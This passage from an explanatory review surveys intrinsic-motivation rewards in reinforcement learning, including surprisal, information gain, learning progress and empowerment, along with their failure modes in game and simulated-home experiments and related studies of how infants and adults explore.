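Most real experiences fall in between. Suppose there is a second coin machine, and the agent thinks its coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The chance of heads on the first flip is 75%, so the expected surprisal is about 0.81 bits. Someone who knew which coin it was would expect 1 bit of surprisal from the fair coin and none from the other, or 0.5 bits on average. The remaining 0.31 bits are information about which coin it is. That part shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes sure of the answer. If the coin turns out to be fair, the expected surprisal rises to 1 bit per flip, even though there is nothing left to learn.

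The noisy TV problem is the tendency of a surprise-seeking agent to fixate on a source of randomness it can never learn to predict. The usual example is a television showing static, where every frame is new and none helps to predict the next. As the agent learns, it has less information left to gain, but the randomness remains, so a reward for surprisal eventually rewards only the randomness. Count bonuses have a similar weakness when they count raw images, because static keeps producing new ones.

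One remedy is to calculate surprise on a filtered version of what the agent sees. The filter is a network trained to predict which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. This mostly requires features that the agent can affect, so the network tends to drop things like static on a distant screen. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this an easy workaround. Elmoznino and colleagues consider the problem still open, because the filter can let through randomness that the agent triggers itself. *CIG* (2026) tests this case with an action that fills part of the agent's view with content the agent can neither predict nor control. Keeping that content helps the network, because a change in it reveals which action the agent took.

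Information gain avoids the problem but is usually impossible to compute exactly, because the agent must list every way the world might be and update the probability of each. That is easy for one ball with two possible colours, but twenty independent yes-or-no unknowns already make more than a million possibilities, and nobody knows how to list all the possibilities for an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

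How the formula measures a change of belief also matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain gives a reward of 4 for the first choice and 3 for the second. Another natural-looking reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once moves the true world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and the others to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning one bit at a time changes the probabilities by a total of 1 at each step, or 3 over the three steps. An agent with that reward would choose to learn less, because learning in steps changes its beliefs more often.

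### Learning progress

Learning progress, the reward that Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robot dog, has several versions. One asks how much better the model predicts an observation after learning from it:

*r* = log₂ *p*_new(*o*) − log₂ *p*_old(*o*)

For the box, the probability of the colour the agent saw rises from ½ to 1, so the reward is 1 bit. For the fair coin, the probability of the outcome the agent saw stays at ½, so the reward is zero. So in the room, learning progress matches information gain, and the agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds.

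Expected learning progress and information gain are not always exactly equal. For the first flip from the machine that may hold a two-headed coin, the expected learning progress is about 0.36 bits, while the information gain is 0.31. The learning progress formula overstates the improvement because it tests the model on the same observation the model has just learned from.

This reward can also take a lot of computation, because a large neural network needs another round of training on each new observation before the agent can receive its reward. Instead of keeping and rerunning the old version of the model, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate how large the old model's error would have been, and subtract the current model's error from that estimate. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the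 information gain, and that when one is zero so is the other. This is enough to remove the reward for watching static, but it doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two experiences always gets the larger reward.

### What a model's predictions can't reveal

Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a way to measure learning with less computation. An in-context learner is a model that adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its internal settings, as large language models do. In principle, a programmer could give it the agent's history twice, once with one observation hidden and once in full, and compare its predictions. The difference would show how much the model learned from that observation, without retraining.

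They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions about the agent's history can equal information gain on average in every environment. This holds even if the predictions are perfect.

A reward based only on a model's predictions for a single step can have the same average whether or not there is anything to learn. For example, a lamp might switch by itself between on and off with probability θ at each step. In one world θ is known to be 0.25, and in another it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average is 0.25 in both, so a perfect model makes the same predictions for a single step, and any reward built from those predictions has the same average. But there is something to learn only in the second world, where one step provides about 0.09 bits of information about θ.

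A reward that used more steps could distinguish these two worlds, since two changes in a row are more likely in the second. But for any fixed number of steps, Elmoznino and colleagues can find another pair of worlds that look identical over that many steps and still differ in how much there is to learn. A finite set of predictions covers only a finite number of steps, so it will always fail to distinguish some pair.

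The theorem shows that every such reward is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't give the size of the error, and a small error might not matter. It also doesn't cover methods that can inspect or retrain the model.

The best reward they found adds up how much an observation improves the model's predictions of everything that comes later. It gives an observation too little credit when later ones provide the same information, although this error fades as the history gets longer. A second error persists because an observation can improve predictions without teaching the agent how the environment works. For example, if the agent already knows that the lamp changes with probability 0.25 at each step, seeing that it is on now still helps to predict whether it will be on at the next step. The agent earns about 0.14 bits a step for this while learning nothing about how the lamp works, so this reward also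 has a small noisy TV problem.

That second error disappears in what statisticians call experimental design, where each result depends on the experiment and the unknown facts but not on the state the last experiment left behind. Coin flips are an example. For the machine that may hold a two-headed coin, the new reward for the first flip is 0.07 bits if there is one later flip to predict and 0.309 bits if there are ten, compared with a true information gain of 0.311 bits. In these settings the in-context learner can also supply ordinary learning progress, by predicting what would happen if the agent repeated the experiment. On average, the new reward is never too high and learning progress is never too low, so the true information gain lies between them.

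The team trained agents on three tasks of this type. In the first, the agent had to work out an unknown mathematical function from measurements that were noisier in some places than others. Agents rewarded for learning progress, or with the new reward, did about as well as agents trained directly on the task. Agents rewarded for surprisal did worse than agents that chose at random, because they went to the noisy places. In the second task, the code-breaking game Mastermind, agents rewarded for surprisal played almost perfectly until the researchers made one colour give scrambled feedback, and then they did worse than random play. The same thing happened in the third task, Alchemy, where the agent has to discover how potions change stones.

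These results support learning progress as a practical substitute for information gain, but only in settings simpler than a real kitchen, where most of what a toddler does changes what she can try next. If she pushes a cup to the edge of the table, for example, it is still there when she reaches for it again.

### Spreading out over the world

Another family of rewards ignores learning and asks only how widely the agent ranges. If *d*(*s*) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state *s*, the entropy of its visited states is

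*H* = −Σ *d*(*s*) log₂ *d*(*s*)

An agent that stays at the light switch scores 0 bits. One that spends a quarter of its time at each object scores 2 bits, the most possible with four objects. Because the score is highest when the agent divides its time evenly, the agent will keep going back to the wall.

This score depends on the agent's behavior as a whole rather than on any single moment, so the agent has to estimate how often it visits every state, which is hard when the states are images. Visiting all states equally often also doesn't necessarily help the agent learn. Viteri and colleagues built a world of three states in which one action would reveal an unknown fact about how the world works. Under this reward, every optimal policy instead went to one of the other states at random and stayed there.

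### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. It uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* is the action and *O* is what the agent then observes,

*I*(*A*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *A*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and *H*(*O* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value this can have over all the ways the agent might mix its actions:

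*E* = max *I*(*A*; *O*)

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) explains that high empowerment requires both variety and control. Suppose the agent turns the light on half the time and off half the time. The outcome then has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the action removes all of it, so the switch provides 1 bit of empowerment. A dial with eight settings would provide 3 bits. The wall provides none. The coin machine also provides none, because although a coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, knowing what the agent did removes none of it.

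The box is less clear. The agent can't choose the colour of the ball, so the colour contributes nothing. But it can choose whether the lid is open, and if the lid counts as part of the outcome, it is as good as a light switch.

| Reward, in bits | Blank wall | Coin machine | Sealed box | Light switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0 | 1 for ever | 1 once | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 1 once | 0 |
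| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 1 once | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0, if only the colour counts | 1 for ever |

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, as *Empowerment* (2013) stresses, so an agent standing by the switch would get its 1 bit per step without touching it. In practice, many programs reward the control that the agent actually exercises, which gives it a reason to keep flipping the switch. Belikov calls the result "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. He doubts that any change to the agent can fix it and suggests changing the environment, for instance by giving the agent a limited supply of energy so that it has to leave the toy and recharge.

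The coin machine would offer some empowerment too if it flipped only when the agent pressed a button and otherwise kept showing the last result. If it now shows heads, tails can appear only after a press, so the outcome gives some information about whether the agent pressed. The best mix of pressing and waiting gives about 0.32 bits of empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment can therefore still be drawn to noise that it can trigger, although a plain switch offers about three times as much empowerment.

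Looking one step ahead can miss control that takes several steps. Belikov gives the example of two actions in a row, each either 0 or 1, where the agent sees a 1 at the end only if the two actions differed. The first action has no visible effect, and an agent that forgets it can't tell what the second will do. The actions seem to provide no control when considered one at a time, but together they provide 1 bit.

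But the number of possible action sequences grows very fast. With four actions and ten steps, there are 1,048,576. An exact calculation also has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every state, according to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026). *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while it is operating.

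A method that needs less computation trains a model to predict the agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it. If *q* is the probability the model gives to the action the agent took, and π is how likely the agent was to take it, the reward is log₂ *q* − log₂ π. At the light switch, the model predicts the action with certainty and the agent was choosing between two equally likely actions, so the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½, or 1 bit. At the original coin machine, what the agent saw doesn't help the model predict the action, so *q* equals π at best and the reward is 0.

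The agent usually has to work out its empowerment from its own world model, which may be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If an agent wrongly thought it could choose the coin's face by tapping the left or right side of the machine, it would overestimate its empowerment by 1 bit.

### Goals the agent sets itself

An agent can also pick a state to aim for and reward itself for getting there. If the goal is *g*, the reward is 1 when the agent is in state *g* and 0 otherwise. This reward is trivial to compute, but the hard part is choosing the goals. An agent that picked whatever goal earned the most reward would keep choosing the nearest easy one, such as having the light on.

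Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes choosing goals by how much better the agent will do than it expects:

*U* = *V* − *V̂*

*V* is the discounted reward the agent would collect in pursuit of a goal, and *V̂* is its current estimate of that reward. If the agent expects 0.2 from trying to open the box but would really get 0.9, the goal is worth 0.7 to it. Once it learns to open the box, its estimate rises to 0.9 and the goal is worth nothing, so it moves on. A goal that is too hard is also worth nothing, because the agent expects to fail and does. Having the light on is worth nothing because the agent already knows how to achieve it.

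The agent needs a value estimate for every goal it might consider, and it has to anticipate which estimates are too low. Gershman acknowledges that the idea is not yet a practical algorithm.

A related method, called Diversity Is All You Need, gives the agent a random label at the start of each run and rewards it when another network can identify the label from the states the agent visits. With eight equally likely labels, the agent can earn up to 3 bits by behaving in eight recognisably different ways. But the differences can be trivial. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a circular field could divide the field into slices, move a little way into a different one for each label, and never see the edge.

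### The same choice under different rewards

Viteri and colleagues compared several of these rewards in one environment, where an alarm may ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. The agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it will never ring. If it does ring, each extra step of delay is half as likely as the one before. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows random colours along with digits the agent controls. If it inspects the machine, the display stays dark. It can hear the alarm either way.

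Inspecting is the better way to learn. An agent that has inspected knows the rules that govern the display, so it can still work out what the display would have shown. An agent that played instead can never be certain that the alarm won't ring later, however long it has been silent.

Even so, most of the rewards favour playing, the choice that teaches the agent less. Surprisal gives 2 bits for the first observation whichever choice the agent makes, but playing then adds another bit at every second step because the colours are random. Empowerment averages half a bit per step for playing, because of the digits, and nothing for inspecting. A count bonus also favours playing if the run is long enough, because the lit display produces more varied observations.

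Information gain favours inspecting, because inspecting yields information sooner. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit at once and another bit, on average, as it listens for the alarm. An agent that plays also gains 2 bits on average, but gains them all by listening. Inspecting gives a higher total reward if later rewards count for even slightly less, or if all rewards count equally but the total stops after a fixed number of steps. The totals are equal only when the agent adds up equally weighted rewards over an endless run. The agent's choice can therefore depend on how it adds up rewards over time, as well as on which quantity is rewarded.

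### Weights, and what counts as a state

Most agents that have an intrinsic reward also have a task. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the main approach, which is a weighted sum:

*r* = α*r*_int + β*r*_ext

Here *r*_int is the intrinsic reward and *r*_ext is the extrinsic reward. In the pure form of the proposal, β is 0. Otherwise the designer has to decide how many points to give per bit, because the theory doesn't determine this. Suppose that tidying the room earns half a point per second and β is 1. An agent that is also rewarded for surprisal will abandon the tidying to watch coin flips if α is above 0.5. If the agent is rewarded for information gain instead, the exact weight matters less in this example, because the box can distract the agent only once.

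Designers often change the balance between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards over time. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) adds a reward for information gain to the game score and steadily reduces that reward's weight from match to match, so that agents explore early and use what they have learned later. The two rewards may also need different discounting. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), giving more weight to the distant future improved performance for the extrinsic reward but hurt exploration for the intrinsic one.

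Before applying any of these formulas, the designer has to choose how to describe the world, and this choice is easy to overlook. If the agent's state is just which object it is facing, maximum entropy means spending a quarter of its time at each. If the state also records the coin's face and whether the light is on, there are six states once the box is open, and the agent should spend twice as long at the coin machine as at the box, even though the room is the same. For this reason, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests two versions of the same novelty bonus, one based on the agent's location and the other on the pixels it sees. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the definition of empowerment includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the world the agent seeks to control.

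Even information gain depends on this choice. Belikov considers an agent that throws a fair die and treats the face that comes up as a hidden fact about the world. Each throw then reveals a new fact, worth log₂ 6 or about 2.6 bits, and the agent can keep throwing forever. Information gain ignored the coin machine only because θ included the coin's fairness but not how each flip would land. Gershman lists robustness to choices like this as one quality of a good rule for picking goals. He says his own rule has it, but he gives specific arguments only for the other qualities on his list.

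Oudeyer and Kaplan's test for an intrinsic reward was that calculating it shouldn't depend on what the signals mean. The formulas here can pass that test even when the descriptions they work on depend on meaning. Someone decided that the room contained four objects, and that the ball's colour mattered but the pattern of dust on the lid did not. Giving the machine a list of objects builds in the expectation that the world divides into objects, which is one of the everyday biases that exploring was supposed to teach. Giving it raw pixels avoids those decisions, but then static and shifting shadows count as new information.

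## What do agents with only such a drive do, and what experience do they gather?

Researchers can use arithmetic to work out what each reward would make an agent do in a room with a coin machine and a sealed box, but in a video game or on a play mat they have to run the agent and watch. Their experiments test whether the drive keeps exploration going and whether that exploration yields experience worth learning from, which are the second and third links of the chain.

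### The robot on the play mat

The robot dog that Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded for learning progress had a very small range of experience. Each of its actions consisted of five numbers. Two aimed its head, two set the strength and angle of a swipe with its leg, and one set how far it crouched to bite. About a second later, it received three yes-or-no readings of whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. Random actions would almost never have produced a bite or a swing.

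Learning progress is hard to measure when a robot can do several things. Suppose it stops trying to grip a ball, which it predicts badly, and turns to look at a wall, which it predicts well. Its errors fall at once, so it is rewarded for progress even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues' program therefore sorted experiences into regions of similar situations and compared errors only within a region. At first there was a single region, so every action looked equally promising and the robot acted at random. As the program split that region into smaller ones, the robot concentrated on those where its predictions improved faster.

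The later stages came in order of how many settings each activity involved: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. Much of this order may therefore have come from the body and the ready-made movements, while the drive added a preference for whatever was currently easiest to improve.

By the end, the robot had thousands of records linking five numbers to three readings. A learner could discover from these records that biting works only when aimed at the toy that can be bitten, but not that actions have lasting effects, because the toys always came to rest before the next action.

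### Video games without the score

Ten years later, agents could learn from images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rewarded agents for surprise, using the filter that keeps mainly what the agent can affect. In a maze built from the shooting game Doom, an agent with no other reward learned to walk along corridors and often reached the farthest rooms. Agents that acted at random tended to get stuck against walls.

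In Super Mario Bros., the curious agent crossed more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it got no reward for surviving. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps dying sees only a small, familiar part of the game, so it has to stay alive to find more surprises.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the same kind of reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The researchers withheld the score and the end-of-game signal, since an agent that receives that signal can do well in some games just by prolonging them. With the filtered reward, agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. With 2,048 copies of Mario running at once, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles,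 the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

Random play is a low bar, but it is still odd that an agent indifferent to points scores so many. Burda and colleagues use Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, to explain this. The longer a rally lasts, the more unusual the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, so surprise and points rise together. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. More generally, game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to progress through the game. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. Good scores are therefore partly evidence about how the games are designed, and everyday settings such as kitchens are not designed so that each discovery leads to the next.

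The researchers saw no agent fixate on noise in these games, so they built a maze where one might. It had nine rooms, and the only extrinsic reward came from reaching a goal. Agents without curiosity never reached it, while those with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, perhaps because, unlike agents driven only by curiosity, they were also rewarded for reaching it.

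### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, with rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* introduced a measure of novelty suited to it. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the images the agent has seen, learning to predict those numbers. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which is large for images unlike any it has trained on. Since the first network always gives the same output for the same image, the second never has to predict a random outcome.

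With this reward alone, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21. In four of five runs, their best game score was 6,700, above the average human score of 4,753, although they never received the score. They picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. They didn't always score that highly, because the reward for handling an object faded as the object became familiar. Training used nearly two billion frames, which is over a year of play at normal speed.

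The researchers also combined exploration rewards with the game score and tested the agents on six games in which points are hard to find:

| Game | Score plus random-network reward | Score plus surprise | Score only | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
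| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The new reward made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely saved the keys it needed to finish the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and keep the keys for later, but it gets an immediate reward for opening a nearby door. In one run, the agent did visit all 24 rooms and finish the level.

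### How the drive and the world model affect each other

An agent's world model helps determine what counts as new or surprising, and the drive determines what experience the model learns from. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied this loop by giving the same drives to two kinds of agent. Both explored a grid with walls, lava that ended the run, and ice that made moves go astray at random. The first kind received its position and the direction it faced. The second saw only images and had to learn its own description of its situation.

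Among agents with the ready-made description, the one seeking information gain discovered the most squares in 10,000 steps, but it died often. A random outcome stops yielding information gain only once the agent has learned how random it is. To learn this about the ice, the agent crossed it repeatedly, and some of those trips ended in the lava. The agent seeking empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent given the sum of both rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its moves there.

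Agents that learned their own description of their surroundings failed in different ways. The agent seeking novelty saw the least variety because its world model kept revising how it represented the same few places, so they kept counting as new. The agent seeking information gain fixated on walls that moved at random. Mantiuk and colleagues had measured how much each image changed this agent's estimate of the current situation, not its knowledge of the rules, so every random move counted as information. Belikov's example of a die, which provides a new fact on every throw, shows the same flaw.

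The behavior of the agent driven by empowerment depended most on its surroundings. In predictable worlds, it settled in open areas away from obstacles. Where obstacles moved at random, standing still could leave it hemmed in, so it kept roaming. When the researchers later tested all the agents on reaching goals in new layouts, novelty and information gain had prepared them better for predictable worlds, and empowerment for random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as either alone. These results come from small grids, but they show that a drive's formula can't be judged separately from the model used to calculate it.

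### Larger worlds, and who directs the exploration

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) trained an agent in photorealistic scans of real homes, with surprise as its only reward. The agent outperformed others trained by reinforcement learning to map buildings, and it could also explore AI-generated worlds unlike any in its training. It needed a persistent world model, a memory of what it had seen on its current visit, and scheduled bursts of random behaviour to get it through long stretches without reward. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a pure exploration drive in a realistic home. Because the homes are scans, though, the agent can walk around a kitchen but can't open a cabinet or drop a cup.

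In the survival game Craftax, Keller and colleagues found that memory mattered too. Exploring with a reward called Never Give Up prepared agents best for learning the game. This reward multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the present situation with others in the same run, and the other uses the random-network method to compare it with everything the agent has ever seen. An agent that explored with this reward for 5 million steps, then practised the game itself for 500,000, scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Because exploring took more steps than that, the approach saves effort only if exploring takes fewer resources per step than practising or if the same exploration serves many tasks.

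These agents' experience also had gaps. Keller and colleagues let some agents rehearse the game inside their world models before playing it. Too much rehearsal made them worse at learning from real play, though this didn't happen when agents controlled a simulated walking body. The researchers suggest the models represented familiar situations accurately but not the steps needed to get further in the game.

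Most of the other large projects, several of which Cloos and colleagues review, rely on something besides an intrinsic reward. POET and XLand widen the range of problems or environments that agents meet as they learn. In Voyager, a prompted language model proposes what to try next in Minecraft and stores programs that worked. SIMA centres on instructions in ordinary language. In *Agent-World* (2026), language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained in many synthetic environments, with rewards for completing tasks. Their behaviour became more varied during training, but the variety came from unfamiliar tools and tasks, since the reward included nothing for curiosity.

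The island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied had no reward and no curriculum, and their initiative came from the language model. Agents running the strongest of three Claude models scored about five times as high as those running the weakest on each sign of play the researchers measured. The agents learned by writing notes. They recorded one discovery that surprised the island's designers, that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. When the researchers erased this from one agent's notes, the agent took nineteen minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point.

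The notes could also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim. Another wrongly concluded that a ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation had no air. A drive to explore gives an agent chances to correct such errors, but only if the agent retests its earlier conclusions.

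These agents also received a text list giving the name, shape, colour and position of every object, so they didn't have to discover objects for themselves.

### How exploration breaks down

Random events can trap an agent even without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded for surprise walked back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action now and then, to guard against memorised solutions. At the edge of a room, one repeated step determined whether the agent stayed or crossed into the next room, where the picture was completely different. The agent could never predict which would happen, so it kept receiving rewards at the doorway. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

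An agent driven only by curiosity gets almost no reward once it has learned everything within reach. Pathak and colleagues took an agent that had explored the first level of Mario and put it in the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. They then trained it further there on its curiosity reward, and its average fell to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't get past, and everything before that point was already familiar. With almost no reward to train on, it gradually lost the skills it had arrived with.

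Agents can also lose the way back to a promising place. An agent usually needs many visits to learn a long route reliably, but the novelty reward for reaching a distant door shrinks with each visit. If the reward fades first, nothing draws the agent back to the door, and it never sees the rooms beyond. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes such rewards as temporary stepping stones. Running more copies of the game at once gives the agent more practice before they fade. The agent's average score was 10,070 with 1,024 copies and 7,570 with 32, although the larger experiment also used ten times as much play.

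Another remedy is to measure novelty within a single run, as Never Give Up does. A corridor that the agent walked many times in earlier runs becomes somewhat rewarding again at the start of the next run, so the agent still has a reason to pass through it.

An agent may also produce endless variety without accomplishing anything. Belikov gives the example of a robot with a notebook. If the robot is rewarded for making the future depend on its choices, it can earn the full reward by filling the notebook with random symbols, since every symbol records a choice. Two agents that can exchange messages can do the same by sending arbitrary ones and replying predictably. Novelty rewards can have a similar problem if a program rescales them within each batch of runs. As the runs become more alike, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so the rewards stay high while exploration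 shrinks.

Random-network agents showed a milder version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. Once they had collected the points they knew how to get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suspect that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience. The agents were practicing the timing of dangerous moves without finding new rooms.

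### Faulty rewards and worlds that run out

Changing the reward while keeping the world the same can show whether the reward caused a failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the random-network reward did much better than the surprise reward with the same network architecture and training method, so the surprise reward caused the pacing between two rooms. The reward was also at least partly responsible for agents fixating on moving walls, because agents with other drives did better in the same worlds.

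Mario's first level, by contrast, has a pit 38% of the way through, and jumping it takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent would earn a large curiosity reward for exploring the other side, but until it makes the jump, it gets no sign that anything is there. Pathak and colleagues regard this as a problem with the learning method more than with curiosity itself. A better formula for the curiosity reward would not help much unless the agent could also find and repeat long sequences of actions.

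An agent can sometimes learn nearly everything its environment offers. A robot on a play mat, for example, has little left to learn once it can bite one toy and bash another. Belikov argues that an agent with a fixed reward may eventually find a limited set of satisfying behaviours and cycle through them. To keep developing, it needs a world that keeps producing new challenges, such as rivals that improve or places that a program keeps generating. Rivals might not be enough, since they could become predictable or divide the territory so that each keeps its own toy. Belikov has proposed experiments with scarce energy and evasive prey to test these ideas, but has not yet reported results.

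When an agent keeps repeating an activity, it can be hard to tell whether it has little left to discover or just isn't curious. Two of the agents on the island spent many hours arranging the same few objects into pictures, which vanished when the island reset each hour. One had already climbed to the highest point, discovered that throwing the rock hard could create new blocks, and measured how high a block could fly. It spent its last fifteen hours laying out stars, hexagrams and constellations, perhaps because the island had little left to discover. The other drew a new figure in each of twenty-five consecutive hours, though it never stood on a raised platform and had left most of the island unexplored.

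Even an agent that explored these worlds thoroughly would miss much of what everyday biases are about. The Atari games have objects, but many of them obey rules that hold in only one game. The scanned homes look real but don't respond to touch, and the island has blocks to throw but no people. None of these experiments let an agent watch a person reach for something and find out what the person wanted.

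## Do these agents explore the way children and adults do?

Psychologists can't directly observe what drives children and adults to explore, so they have to infer it from what people look at, pick up and choose to practise. They then ask which of the engineers' rewards would produce the same behaviour. The inference is difficult because what a person finds surprising or useful depends on what they already know.

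### What holds an infant's attention

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes that repeatedly opened and closed. The first time a box opened, it always contained a toy. After that, the toy appeared with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for one second.

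The researchers calculated the surprisal of every event for an ideal learner that started with no idea how often the toy would appear. If the toy has appeared each of the first four times the box opened, this learner gives it a 5/6 chance of appearing again. Another appearance then has a surprisal of about 0.3 bits, and an empty box has a surprisal of about 2.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a 42% chance.

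The effect was small. Infants were about 5% more likely to look away when surprisal was one standard deviation from the average, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. At one standard deviation from the average, they were 31% or 43% more likely to look away, depending on whether the ideal learner took account of which toy had just appeared.

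So these infants preferred moderate surprise to as much surprise as possible, but that preference is different from a desire to learn. A toy that appears at random half the time stays close to the level of surprisal that held infants' attention best, so an infant who sought only moderate surprise could get stuck watching it, as a surprise-seeking agent would at the coin machine. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood* argues more generally that attraction to novelty, surprise and moderate complexity isn't enough for efficient learning.

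### How infants investigate an impossible event

Infants don't always turn away from highly unexpected things. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-olds a toy, such as a car, rolling down a ramp and behind a screen, with a wall in its path. They then removed the screen to reveal the toy either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. Other infants saw a toy pushed along a surface. It either stayed on the surface or went over the edge and hung in the air. Each infant then had a minute to explore that toy and a new one.

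The 20 infants who had seen a toy do something impossible preferred that toy. The 20 who had seen an ordinary event explored both toys about equally. Infants who had watched the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had watched it float tended to drop it.

After the researchers controlled for the type of event, whether the event was possible accounted for about 14% of the variation in which toy the infants preferred. The equivalent figure for banging versus dropping was 21%. These effects are sizeable, but only ten infants saw each version of each event, and the difference in dropping fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

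Impossible events also helped infants learn. In another experiment, with 40 infants, the researchers moved the toy up and down while playing a sound such as a squeak. Only infants who had seen the toy do something impossible learned to connect it with the sound. When the researchers instead used a new toy straight after an impossible event, infants did not learn the connection, so greater alertness alone doesn't explain the learning.

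Infants also investigate events that are unlikely but physically possible. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Zi Sim and Fei Xu in which 13-month-olds watched someone draw balls, apparently at random, from two boxes that each held balls of many colours. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the box from which the person had drawn balls of only one colour.

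It isn't obvious why infants looked away from the least likely events in one laboratory and investigated them in another. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very unlikely event may be a sign that there is no pattern to learn. A toy that passes through a wall might instead be a sign that there is something worth learning about the toy, especially if the infant can pick it up.

Different behaviour is not enough to show that two learners have different drives. A toy on the far side of a wall surprises only a learner that expects walls to stop toys. A machine without that expectation could have the same drive as an infant and still take no special interest in the toy. It would also have no reason to bang the toy instead of dropping it.

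### What adults choose to practise

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learning progress, the reward that guided the robot dog, also guided 382 adults playing an online game. The players guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. In three families of monsters, a monster's appearance predicted which food it liked, by rules that ranged from easy to hard. In a fourth family, the monsters' tastes were random. Players made 15 guesses about each family, then chose which family to guess about on each of another 250 turns.

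The researchers modelled how attractive each family was to a player as

*U* = *w*₁ × PC + *w*₂ × LP

Here PC is the proportion of the last 15 guesses about that family that were correct, and LP is how much that proportion changed between the earlier and later guesses. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are specific to each player. For 74% of the players who were not told to learn, this model fitted their choices better than a model with either term alone or one that assumed random choice.

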